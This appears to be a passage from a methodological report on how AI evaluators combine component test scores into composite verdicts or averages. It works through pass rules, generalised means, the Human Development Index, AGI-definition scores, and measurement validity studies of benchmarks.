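The 99th-percentile profile is much stricter. With the same correlations, only about 1 person in 100,000 would be that good at everything, so even a sample of several thousand would probably contain no such person. But Burnell and colleagues accurately describe a system with this profile as able to match almost anyone in the sample across the board. At most 1% of people beat it on each faculty, so at most 10% beat it on one or more of the ten.

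People don't need to be good at everything, because an employer can hire one person who reasons well and another who gets on with customers, whereas a general-purpose system has to do whatever its users ask. This is a reasonable argument for a demanding standard such as the median profile, but it doesn't justify calling that standard "human level", because a system that failed it could still be better all round than most people.

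If the faculties have correlations of 0.5, the mark would have to be at about the 14th percentile for half of people to pass on all ten. This means a typical person scores below about 86% of people on their weakest faculty. But a system at the 14th percentile on everything wouldn't resemble a typical person, since it would lack the strengths that most people have in other faculties. "Human level" is therefore too vague for a verdict. A clearer verdict would be "above the median on each of ten faculties, compared with adults who finished secondary school."

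Even that verdict requires a fairly large human sample. If a system beats 55 people out of 100, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the system may still be below the true median. AwarenessBench's 36 people would give a wider margin. Burnell and colleagues ask evaluators to quantify the uncertainty from task quality, from tests that don't isolate the right faculty, and from systems that answer differently each time. They use the 99th percentile instead of the best score in the sample, which would be a somewhat stronger test, because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate.

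### How errors add up

Errors on the tests accumulate differently under each rule. Suppose an evaluator tests five abilities. A system that has an ability passes its test 90% of the time, and one that lacks it passes 5% of the time, by guessing or because of flawed test items. Assume for now that errors on different tests are independent, so a wrong result on one test doesn't make a wrong result on another more likely.

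A system with all five abilities passes each test 90% of the time, so it passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. The all-components rule therefore rejects a fully able system 41% of the time. A system with none of the abilities fails each test 95% of the time, so it fails all five with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%. It passes at least one test the other 23% of the time, and the any-component rule then wrongly credits it with the composite capability.

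| Passes required | A system with all five abilities passes | A system with none passes |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 1 time in 3.2 million |
| At least four | 92% | 0.003% |
| At least three | 99% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| Any one | 99.999% | 23% |

Requiring three or four passes looks much better than either extreme in this table, which leaves out systems that have only some of the abilities. If the claim is that a system has all five abilities, a system with four should fail. It passes only 3% of the time under the all-components rule (0.9⁴ × 0.05), but 67% of the time if the evaluator requires only four passes. With the lower pass mark, she rejects fewer systems that have all five abilities but accepts most of those that lack one.

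It is better to keep the rule that matches the claim and improve the tests. For a fully able system to pass all five tests 95% of the time, each test has to detect its ability about 99% of the time, because 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. To keep false passes under the any-component rule to 5%, each test's false-pass rate has to be about 1%. The problem is worse with ten tests. Under the DeepMind protocol, if each comparison was right 90% of the time, a system that really was above the median on all ten faculties would score above it on all ten only 35% of the time.

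### When errors have a common cause

Errors on different tests are often correlated. If all five tests use the same answer format, a system that gets the format wrong may fail every one. If the same language model grades all five, a system that writes in a style that model scores highly may pass them all. The next table compares independent errors with the extreme case in which one wrong result means all five are wrong.

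| | Independent errors | Errors always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| A system with all five abilities passes all five tests | 59% | 90% |
| A system with none passes all five tests | 1 time in 3.2 million | 5% |
| A system with none passes at least one test | 23% | 5% |
| A system with all five abilities passes no test | 1 time in 100,000 | 10% |

When errors are correlated, the all-components rule rejects fewer able systems, and the any-component rule accepts fewer systems that have none of the abilities. But correlation also removes most of each rule's protection against the opposite error. For example, passing five tests is very strong evidence that a system has at least one of the abilities if errors are independent, but no better evidence than passing one test if errors always occur together.

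Real tests will usually fall somewhere between these columns. An evaluator can get an idea of where by running each test in two formats, or having two graders score it, and checking whether the change alters the results on all five tests at once. Burnell and colleagues recommend varying the structure and format of the tasks because quirks of one format can artificially raise or lower scores. Varying the tasks within each faculty should also make it less likely that one quirk distorts the results for every faculty.

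### Choosing pupils for gifted programmes

American schools face the same choice of rule when they select pupils for gifted programmes, usually from some mixture of ability tests, school achievement and teachers' ratings. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compared the all-components rule ("and"), the any-component rule ("or") and the average ("mean") by the number of pupils each selects, how much those pupils differ in ability, and how accurate the selection is. It also simulated the complicated system that Georgia requires its schools to use. According to Long and colleagues, the main result was that the "or" rule selected far more pupils than the "and" rule, and the pupils it selected had more varied academic profiles.

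According to NCRGE's *Improving Identification Practices in Gifted Education*, a summary from an American research centre, fewer than a third of the pupils in the top 10% on cognitive ability were also in the top 10% on teachers' ratings. In a district with 1,000 pupils, each measure picks out 100. The "and" rule selects the pupils on both lists, who number at most 33, and the "or" rule selects those on either list, who number at least 167. A district could therefore make its programme at least five times as large by switching from "and" to "or", without changing a test or a pass mark.

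These figures are close to what normal scores with a correlation of 0.5 would produce, and the same model gives a figure for the mean:

| Rule | Pupils selected out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Both measures ("and") | 32 |
| Average of the two ("mean") | 69 |
| Either measure ("or") | 168 |

The average selects fewer than 100 because the pass mark is the same as for a single score, about 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and an average of two imperfectly correlated scores is extreme less often. An evaluator who switches from single scores to an average therefore has to set a lower pass mark to avoid accidentally making the test stricter.

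Schools often use teachers' ratings to decide which pupils will take a proper test. This is also an "and" rule because pupils must pass both stages, so those with low ratings are excluded even if they would have done well on the test. Even when the first stage lets through the top 30% on ratings, it excludes almost 30% of the pupils in the top 10% on ability. NCRGE advises schools never to use ratings as the only screen. The same thing happens when an evaluator gives every AI system twenty quick questions and runs the expensive memory test only on those that do well.

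Long and colleagues applied 64 selection systems to data on 40,981 pupils in seven districts, combining 16 rules, such as "ability and either maths or reading", with two pass marks and two comparison groups. None of these systems selected pupils from poorer families, or Black and Latino pupils, in proportion to their numbers, because these groups had lower scores on the measures themselves. No rule can correct a difference that is present in every component. If every test of an assistant's memory gives lower scores for answers in long sentences, the assistant will look forgetful whether the evaluator requires it to pass every test, pass any one test or reach a pass mark on average.

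### One success in five, or five out of five

AI systems often give different answers to the same question, so evaluators run each task several times. The same rules apply to combining these attempts. If a system succeeds at a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, it fails all five attempts with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, and succeeds in all five with probability 0.7⁵, or 17%.

| Claim | Successes required in five attempts | Chance that the system passes |
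|---|---|---|
| It can do the task | at least one | 99.8% |
| It usually does the task | at least three | 84% |
| It does the task every time | five | 17% |

Benchmark developers often call the first of these rules pass@5 and the last pass^5. The two are easy to confuse, and a company that wants to impress its customers has a reason to prefer pass@5 because it is easier to pass.

An evaluator should require only one success in several attempts when the user can try repeatedly and recognise a good result. A programmer, for example, can run a model's code and ask again if it fails. The same standard suits dangerous abilities, since an attacker needs to break into a computer only once. But a family that relies on an assistant for its appointments can't use the best of five reminders, because it doesn't know which one is right. For that use, the evaluator should count the tasks that the assistant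 gets right on every attempt.

Requiring only one success also makes guessing much more effective. On a four-option question, a system that guesses at random each time has a 76% chance of being right at least once in five attempts. This standard therefore suits only tasks where a lucky success is very unlikely, such as writing a working program.

The 17% and the 99.8% both depend on the attempts being independent. Suppose a second system always succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 30. Its average is also 70%, but so is its score, whether the evaluator requires one success or five. A developer would need to make the first system more consistent, but give the second whatever it lacks for the other 30 tasks. To tell the two systems apart, an evaluator has to keep the result of every attempt at every task.

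Allowing repeated attempts can also hide a failure to combine abilities. Suppose a job needs three abilities at once, and each works 70% of the time. If the evaluator credits each ability after one success in five attempts, the system is credited with all three 99% of the time. But if the three succeed or fail independently, it completes the job in a single attempt only 34% of the time (0.7³). The 99% figure supports the claim that the system has the abilities, but a customer would care more about the 34%.

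Showing that an ability is absent takes many more attempts. A system that succeeds 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing five times in a row, so five failures don't show that the ability is absent. To show with the same confidence that the success rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a success. If a million people then use the system, a rate just under 1% could still mean thousands of successes.

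## Averaging components into a graded score

With a pass mark of 60, an assistant that scores 61 on recalling events gets the same credit as one that scores 99. An evaluator who wants to keep that difference can average the component scores instead. Different kinds of average vary in how far a high score on one component can make up for a low score on another.

### One formula for several averages

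The *generalised mean* covers the common averages in one formula. For n scores x₁ to xₙ and an exponent p, it is:

- M = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. When p is −1, it is the *harmonic mean*, which is n divided by the sum of 1/x over all scores x. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 the result approaches the *geometric mean*, the nth root of the product of the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. The next table shows four of these averages for the three hypothetical memory systems from the start of the report.

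| Exponent | Average | A (90, 90, 30) | B (65, 65, 65) | C (95, 20, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | arithmetic | 70 | 65 | 45 |
| 0 | geometric | 62 | 65 | 34 |
| −1 | harmonic | 54 | 65 | 27 |
| minus infinity | lowest score | 30 | 65 | 20 |

B's scores are all 65, so every average gives it 65. A is ahead of B when the exponent is above about 0.3 and behind when it is lower.

The exponent also determines how large a gain on one component offsets a loss on another. A small change in a component with score x moves the mean in proportion to x^(p−1), so offsetting a one-point loss there takes a gain of (y/x)^(1−p) points on a component with score y. Suppose A scores 30 on updating and 90 on facts. If it loses a point on updating, it needs 1 extra point on facts to keep the same arithmetic mean, about 3 to keep the same geometric mean and about 9 to keep the same harmonic mean. If only the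 lowest score counts, no gain on facts can offset the loss.

For larger changes, the geometric mean lets a system make up for halving one score by doubling another. But the harmonic mean can never exceed the lowest score times the number of components, so a system with 10 on one of three components can't get above 30, however well it does on the other two.

How much a high score on one component should make up for a low score on another depends on how the components work together. Storing and retrieving are stages of one process, so their success rates multiply. The geometric mean suits such stages because it ranks systems in the same order as the product does. If either score is zero, the composite should be zero too, since an assistant that stores nothing has nothing to retrieve. But an assistant can be useful if it remembers only facts or only events. If users would give up ten points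 on events for ten on facts, whatever the starting scores, the arithmetic mean describes their preferences.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one score for each country. *Reconstructing the Human Development Index at the Individual Level from Survey Microdata* (2026) explains that the index used an arithmetic mean until 2009 and then switched to a geometric mean. The change was meant to stop excellence in one dimension from fully making up for a serious deficiency in another.

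da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, point out that the geometric mean still allows full compensation, only in proportions instead of points. It also sets no minimum that a country must reach. The change may not affect rankings much either. They made up scores for ten countries on five measures, and eight of the countries have no zeros. On either mean, those eight come out in the same order, except that second and third place swap.

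The geometric mean is meant to keep income from outweighing health, but because it trades scores proportionally, it can also do the opposite when income is the lowest score. Suppose a poor country scores 0.8 on health, 0.6 on schooling and 0.2 on income, and then its health score falls to 0.77 while its income score rises to 0.21. The arithmetic mean falls, because health lost three times as much as income gained. The geometric mean rises, because income grew by 5% and health shrank by less than 4%.

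An AI developer would face the same incentive. If an assistant scores 80 on recalling a user's allergies and 20 on recalling her favourite films, an extra point on films raises the geometric mean about four times as much as an extra point on allergies.

### Four answers out of 4,520

In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) used a harmonic mean to combine each model's accuracies on 23 reasoning tasks, such as solving logic puzzles and recognising sarcasm. They wanted to reward broadly capable models, and they argue that an ordinary average can be high when a model excels at a few tasks and fails at others. Several models got zero on some tasks, which would have made their harmonic means zero, so the researchers added 1 to every accuracy before taking the mean.

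The plain averages in the next table come from the published task scores.

| Model | Lowest task score | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 16.0 | 54.3 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 35.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.5 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 22.8 | 6.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 almost completely failed several tasks, while o3-mini scored at least 16% on all of them. The harmonic mean reflects this difference, which the plain average hides.

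But the comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash depends heavily on four answers in a benchmark of 4,520 questions. DeepSeek-R1 did better on 16 tasks, worse on six and equally well on one. Two of the six, tracking the properties of objects and finding times for meetings, have 200 questions each. DeepSeek-R1 got none of these right, while Gemini got three right on the first task and one on the second. Four more correct answers, split the same way, would have raised DeepSeek-R1's harmonic mean from 6.8 to 9.5.

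The 1 that Kazemi and colleagues added is also arbitrary. If they had added 5, both models would have scored about 18. A very low score may not reflect poor reasoning, because they report that scores below random guessing mostly came from models that broke down before giving a final answer.

They also made a smaller version with 20 questions per task, which they scored with a plain average because each task had so few examples. A harmonic mean requires low scores to be measured accurately, and one lucky answer changes a low score by a large proportion. DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.2 on the smaller version and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 27.0, the reverse of their order on the full benchmark.

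### GPT-5's ten scores

Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten domains equally, so their AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the domain scores. These are their results, as percentages of each domain.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
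| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can mislead. A system could score 90% overall and zero on memory storage, and they say the resulting kind of amnesia would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the profile of component scores along with the total.

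Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total. The method calculates the generalised mean at every exponent from −1 to 1 and then averages the results, which gives the area under a curve. GPT-5 gets 24 and GPT-4 gets 7. (The paper uses an average of 58 for GPT-5, from the first version of *A Definition of AGI*.)

| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 58 |
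| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over the range | 7 | 24 |

Averaging over exponents still requires choosing where the range starts and ends. GPT-5 scores almost nothing at most negative exponents, so including those down to −1 roughly halves its result. With the current domain scores, the same method gives GPT-5 about 45 over the range from 0 to 1, and about 12 over the range from −3 to 1. Fourati chose −1 to 1 because uneven profiles fall to zero at lower exponents, while higher ones hide serious weaknesses. That aim is reasonable, but GPT-5's score is already close to zero well before the exponent gets down to −1.

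### What to do with a zero

The collapse comes from one number, the zero for storage, which GPT-5 got because the test rules exclude its context window and external tools. Nobody can divide by zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth, treating scores as fractions of 1. The geometric mean shows what this does:

1. Multiply the other nine scores: 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.00726.
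2. If the zero stands, the product of all ten is 0, and so is the geometric mean.
3. If one millionth replaces it, the product is 0.00000000726. The tenth root is 0.15, or 15%.
4. If 0.01 replaces it, the product is 0.0000726. The tenth root is 0.39, or 39%.

The choice affects Fourati's own measure less, but still a good deal.

| Replacement for the zero | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|
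| none | 0 | 22 |
| one millionth | 15 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 39 | 36 |

Fourati describes the replacement as a minimal detectable competence, or noise floor. But the storage test can't detect scores anywhere near as small as a millionth. Hendrycks and colleagues give storage ten points, report only whole points, and describe current models as scoring "near 0%". A true score of 1% would fit their table as well as zero would. The noise floor should therefore be at least 0.01, and a floor of 0.01 would raise GPT-5's score from 23 to 36.

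The value that replaces the zeros also affects comparisons between models, because GPT-4 has four zeros and GPT-5 has one. GPT-5's geometric mean is 66 times GPT-4's with a floor of one millionth, but only about four times GPT-4's with a floor of one hundredth.

The geometric mean also distorts the value of progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose storage score has risen to 30%. With a floor of one millionth, this raises the total from 15 to 54. The first percentage point of storage accounts for 23 points of that gain and the next 29 for only about 16, so a developer could gain more by giving a model a minimal memory than by making that memory useful.

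Dividing an ability into more components makes this problem worse, because each added component could score zero. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's auditory score from its five parts. GPT-5 had full marks for recognising speech and two thirds for the quality of its voice, but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling the sounds of words apart. The weighted arithmetic mean is 60%, and the weighted geometric mean is 1.4%. Fourati concludes that the original score was inflated. It is at least as reasonable to conclude that a geometric mean summarises these abilities poorly, since a system that perfectly transcribes speech clearly has more than 1.4% of what most users want from its hearing.

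The method works better when no score is zero. Fourati also applied it to 17 benchmarks on which four models all scored above zero. From those published scores, GPT-5.1 has a higher arithmetic mean than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58 to 56) but a lower geometric mean (40 to 42), mainly because it scored 3.5 on a test of understanding computer screens, where Claude scored 36.2. This result does not depend on a replacement value for zeros.

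### Does the weakest faculty limit the rest?

Fourati's main argument for penalising unevenness has four steps:

1. Human abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs a durable memory.
2. In complex engineered systems, the weakest part limits what the whole can do.
3. So a system with a severe deficit in an essential faculty isn't generally intelligent, however high its average.
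4. So a score for general intelligence should fall steeply when any faculty is very weak.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept something close to the second step. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, but they still add up the domain scores.

The evidence for the first step is that human abilities are correlated and that limits on working memory or speed can hold back reasoning. But GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing despite a zero for memory storage, so the lack of storage doesn't prevent those abilities. It limits tasks that need storage, such as a project that lasts for weeks, and a low storage score predicts trouble on those tasks much better than any average of ten domains. The zero may not matter for a task that fits in one conversation.

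The third step is more convincing, but it concerns whether a system counts as generally intelligent, which is a yes-or-no question. An evaluator who considers storage essential can require it directly, whereas a steep penalty still lets a system with no storage get a respectable score.

Fourati also argues that the new measure agrees better with results on difficult benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% and GPT-5 at its high setting about 10%, both closer to GPT-5's new score of 24 than to its old score of 58. GPT-4's new score of 7 is close to the 6% that Fourati cites for it on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

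Two models are far too few to show that the measures agree. The second match also compares different models, since Kazemi and colleagues tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, whereas the domain scores are for the GPT-4 of 2023. Their 6% is a harmonic mean, and GPT-4o's plain average on the same tasks is 23%, close to GPT-4's 27%. The scores are therefore close whether both methods penalise unevenness or neither does, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer one method.

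The match with ARC-AGI-2 hasn't lasted, as the best scores there have since passed 90%. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for storage would get only about 38 on Fourati's measure, so a model can do extremely well on the puzzles without a high score for balance. ARC-AGI-2 tests one kind of reasoning, so there was little reason to expect its results to track a summary of memory, hearing and speed.

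### Averages that can handle a zero

An evaluator can penalise unevenness without multiplying or dividing by a score. da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe averaging the lowest score with the arithmetic mean, which gives GPT-5 (0 + 57) / 2 = 28.5 and GPT-4 13.5. If GPT-5's storage score rose from 0 to 1%, its total would rise by about half a point, instead of the 23 points that the geometric mean can add. With ten components, a point on the weakest is worth as much as 11 points on any other. Readers can see this weighting, though someone still has to decide whether it is right.

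Another method in their review, the Adjusted Mazziotta-Pareto Index, adjusts the arithmetic mean by a penalty that grows with the spread of the scores. Subtracting this penalty directly from GPT-5's average lowers it by 17 points, to 40. But a penalty for spread can lower a system's total when the system improves. On this calculation, GPT-5 would get a slightly higher total if its mathematics score fell from 100 to 99, because its scores would be more even. A measure of ability shouldn't fall when a system improves on one component without getting worse on any other, and every generalised mean meets that condition.

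### Equal weights and unequal influence

Every average also needs weights, and "equal weights" can mean several things. In AwarenessBench, Li and colleagues weight the four dimensions equally, but metacognition has three functions and the other dimensions have four each. A metacognitive function therefore counts for 1/12 of the total and any other function for 1/16. Weighting functions equally would make each count for 1/15, while weighting items equally would make functions with more items count for more.

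Splitting a component also increases its weight. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storage and retrieval as two domains, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the AGI score. If it were one domain out of nine, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 61. Hendrycks and colleagues say their weights are one of many possible configurations and that they chose equal weights to prioritise breadth.

Even when the weights are equal, the components may not have equal influence on the ranking. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, illustrate this with a dean who rates lecturers on publications, teaching and administration, each with a weight of one third. They measure a component's influence by its squared correlation with the total. Suppose the three scores are unrelated, and that publications have a variance of 7 while the other two have a variance of 1. The sum then has a variance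 of 9, of which publications contribute 7. Publications account for 78% of the differences between lecturers' totals, and teaching and administration for 11% each. (The paper gives 1.6% for each of the last two, but the three shares have to add up to 100%.)

The same thing happens with AI systems. If models range from 20 to 95 on recalling events but only from 90 to 94 on recalling facts, their scores on events will almost entirely determine how their averages rank. In AwarenessBench, the variance of the models' scores is about twice as high in the most varied dimension as in the least varied (9.6² against 6.8²), so the most varied dimension contributes about twice as much to differences in the total, ignoring correlations between dimensions.

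The dean could divide each score by its standard deviation, which gives all three the same spread, but correlations can still make their influence unequal. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is related to publications, the squared correlation with the total is 0.66 for both teaching and administration but only 0.23 for publications. The two related components reinforce each other, so publications count for much less. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index, and found that weights hardly ever matched influence. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights could have given the components the importance the developers intended.

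A component can even correlate negatively with the total score that includes it. Li and colleagues report that scores on meta-monitoring and self-image tend to be lower in models with higher overall awareness scores, although both functions have positive weights. A buyer who chose the model with the highest total would, if anything, get one that is worse at tracking which information it used.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback too, because a model's score would then depend on which other models the evaluator tested, and could change when a new one was added even if the model itself stayed the same. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the score. In an arithmetic mean, the ratio of two weights determines how much of a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. A customer who wants to know how good an assistant is for her should therefore set the weights by how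 much of one component she would give up for another. She needn't worry if all the assistants are equally good at recalling facts and that component doesn't affect their ranking. Someone who publishes a ranking and says that it gives equal importance to every component should check how strongly each one correlates with the total.

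## Checking whether the components belong in one score

An evaluator can average the scores from any set of tests, even unrelated ones. Researchers can check whether a total makes sense by looking at how the component scores relate to each other and to other tests. The pattern they should look for depends on how the components are supposed to relate to the construct.

### Two measurement models

In a *reflective* model, the construct causes the component scores. The score on component i is:

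- xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Here η is how much of the construct a system has, λᵢ (the *loading*) is how strongly the component's score depends on it, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the score, such as lucky guesses. If one memory ability determines how well assistants recall facts, recall events and update old information, an assistant with more of it should do better on all three, so the scores should correlate. If the scores are standardised and the εᵢ are unrelated, the correlation between two components is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 imply a correlation of 0.56.

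A scorer can also drop a component without losing much. If three components each have a loading of 0.8, the average of all three correlates with the construct at 0.92, and the average of any two correlates at 0.88.

In a *formative* model, the components make up the construct:

- η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

Each γ is a weight, and ζ stands for anything that contributes to the construct but isn't on the list. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score, which combines five observations of a newborn, including pulse and breathing. The five don't have to correlate, but a doctor who left out breathing would be scoring something else. The same applies to the hypothetical memory system that scored 90 on facts, 90 on events and 30 on updating. If the evaluator dropped updating, the system's average would rise from 70 to 90,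 but it would then describe memory only for things that never go out of date.

The reflective model suits components that are signs of a construct, and the formative model suits components that are parts of it. Weak correlations between components can be evidence against the reflective model, but strong correlations can't establish it, because parts may correlate too. For example, countries with more schooling tend to have higher incomes, although neither is a sign of the other.

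A formative score therefore needs different evidence. *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* lists whether the components cover the construct, whether each is relevant, whether any overlap too much, how the total relates to outside variables, and how much the total changes when a component is left out. Estimating the weights from data also requires at least two outcomes of the construct, according to *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families*. For an assistant's memory, these might be how often users have to repeat themselves and how many appointments the assistant misses.

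### Is a formative score a measurement?

Edwards (2011) argued in *The fallacy of formative measurement* that formative measurement depends on hard-to-defend ideas about constructs, measures and causes. A measure is a recorded score, and recording a score can't produce the attribute. The formative equation also has no error term for each component, so it treats every score as free of error, even when lucky guesses raised it. If the components are different things, Edwards would measure each one with separate reflective items. Edwards also links the formative model to principal components analysis, which calculates weighted sums of observed scores, so on this view a formative total only summarizes those scores.

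Bollen and Diamantopoulos defended formative models in 2017. In a commentary, Hardin (2017), in *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators*, credits them with three convincing points:

- Constructs exist independently of their measures. A baby's breathing affects its health whether or not a doctor writes anything down.
- Theory determines whether an indicator causes a construct or measures it.
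- The estimated meaning of a construct can shift with the other variables in an analysis under either model, so this isn't a special weakness of the formative one.

These points are a good defence of a formative model that includes a theory and a term for what the listed components leave out. The average in a typical AI benchmark has neither. It is calculated entirely from the component scores, so Edwards's description fits it. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls formative models "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or some other authority decides which criteria make up the construct, as in professional accreditation. Accreditation can be very useful, but the people who write its criteria have to justify them by what the profession requires rather than by how the criteria correlate with each other.

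### Components that fall as the total rises

The negative correlations of meta-monitoring and self-image with AwarenessBench's overall score are surprising, because that score includes both functions, which pushes the correlations upwards.

The reflective model implies that more awareness should raise every score, so under that model the scorer should remove the two functions from the total or assign them to a different construct. Under the formative model, she should keep them if the definition of awareness requires them, and publish their scores beside the total, since a developer could raise the total while making both worse. Li and colleagues average them into the total but also recommend watching them separately as "sentinel" indicators in safety reviews, which only makes sense if they aren't interchangeable with the rest.

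The scorer should first check how each component was scored. Weak models' meta-monitoring scores may be inflated because they come mostly from easy problems. For self-image, a model answers each personal question ten times, and its score is the sum of the squared shares of each answer. Ten identical answers score 1, while five "vanilla" and five "chocolate" score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The result depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Li and colleagues used 0.7 for models that don't reason at length, but the reasoning models may have run at another value. If it was higher, those models would look less consistent for a reason unrelated to self-image.

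Eighteen models are also very few for this purpose. The 15 functions form 105 pairs, with correlations from −0.70 to 0.91. If none of the functions were related, about five pairs would still have correlations above 0.47 or below −0.47 by chance, and the probability that at least one pair reached 0.70 or −0.70 would be roughly one in eight.

The next table gives the correlations between the four dimensions, calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix, which differ somewhat from those in its main text.

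| | Self-awareness | Social awareness | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Self-awareness | | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Social awareness | | | 0.61 |

Metacognition seems to fit least well with the other components, but single models have a large effect on the correlations. The correlation between self-awareness and situational awareness rises from 0.45 to 0.66 when Gemini 2.5 Flash in its non-thinking mode is excluded, and excluding GPT-4 lowers the correlation between metacognition and self-awareness from 0.15 to zero.

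These calculations treat the 18 models as independent, but the models come from only five developers, and two are the same model with thinking switched on and off. With 18 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level, and with five it has to reach 0.88. The right threshold is somewhere in between, so the strongest positive correlations are probably real. The negative ones justify further investigation, but not yet a redesign of the benchmark.

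### Agreeing with some tests and not others

A measure has *convergent validity* if it correlates strongly with other measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity* if it correlates less strongly with measures of different constructs. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, counts both as evidence of construct validity, which is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. For instance, a new test of stage recognition should rank models much as an existing one does, and noticeably differently from a maths test.

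In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several constructs with several methods. An evaluator could test both stage recognition and memory for facts with multiple-choice questions and with longer tasks. If scores on the two multiple-choice tests correlate more strongly than scores on the two tests of stage recognition, the scores may reflect the format more than the abilities.

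Desai and colleagues adapted this approach in September 2026. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what each is meant to measure. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median and four with answer-format problems. They then compared the model rankings on the other 48.

Scores on benchmarks for the same capability were generally correlated, but often no more strongly than scores on benchmarks for different capabilities. Scores on safety benchmarks were often poorly correlated even when the benchmarks were meant to measure the same thing, and some pairs were negatively correlated.

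They also predicted individual held-out answers for each pair of benchmarks, first with one ability score per model and then with a separate score for each benchmark. They judged the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how much separate scores improved that chance, in percentage points.

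| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and knowledge | 0.2 |
| Reasoning and knowledge | 1.1 |
| Reasoning and reasoning | 1.6 |
| Over-refusal and over-refusal | 1.0 |
| Refusal and refusal | 2.1 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 6.2 |

Separate scores help more for a pair of reasoning benchmarks than for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, so the labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" don't correspond to different abilities in these data. Refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal tests check whether it turns down harmless ones. These two clearly do differ, since models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other.

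A total score that combines refusing harmful requests, such as help with a bomb, and agreeing to harmless ones, such as help with a bonfire, would fail as a reflective measure of safety. It is reasonable as a formative measure because customers want an assistant that does both.

Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they reduced format to two categories, graded by another language model or not, the effect of concept disappeared.

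Some benchmarks may be mislabeled. BBQ gives a model a short social scene and asks a question that the scene doesn't answer, such as whether the man or the woman is strong. A biased model might pick the man, but so might a model that reasons badly. The average correlation of BBQ accuracy with reasoning benchmarks is 0.15 higher than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

These findings held for models released both before and after October 2024. But Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could make capability benchmarks correlate regardless of what they measure. They also note that weak correlations between safety benchmarks may reflect a concept with several parts, as with the Apgar score, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that a benchmark is bad.

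### Searching for one ability to refuse

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, October 2026) is a narrower audit that tests whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests explains models' scores in HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. Almost every model passed three of the four relevant datasets, so only HarmBench still separated them. The researchers analysed 398 HarmBench items for 81 models.

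There are three kinds of items: direct harmful requests, harmful requests inside a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted statistical models to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. The table converts their error measure into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each statistical model gave to the actual answer.

| Abilities assumed | All items | Without copyright items |
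|---|---|---|
| One | 63% | 75% |
| One, with an allowance for guessing | 72% | not reported |
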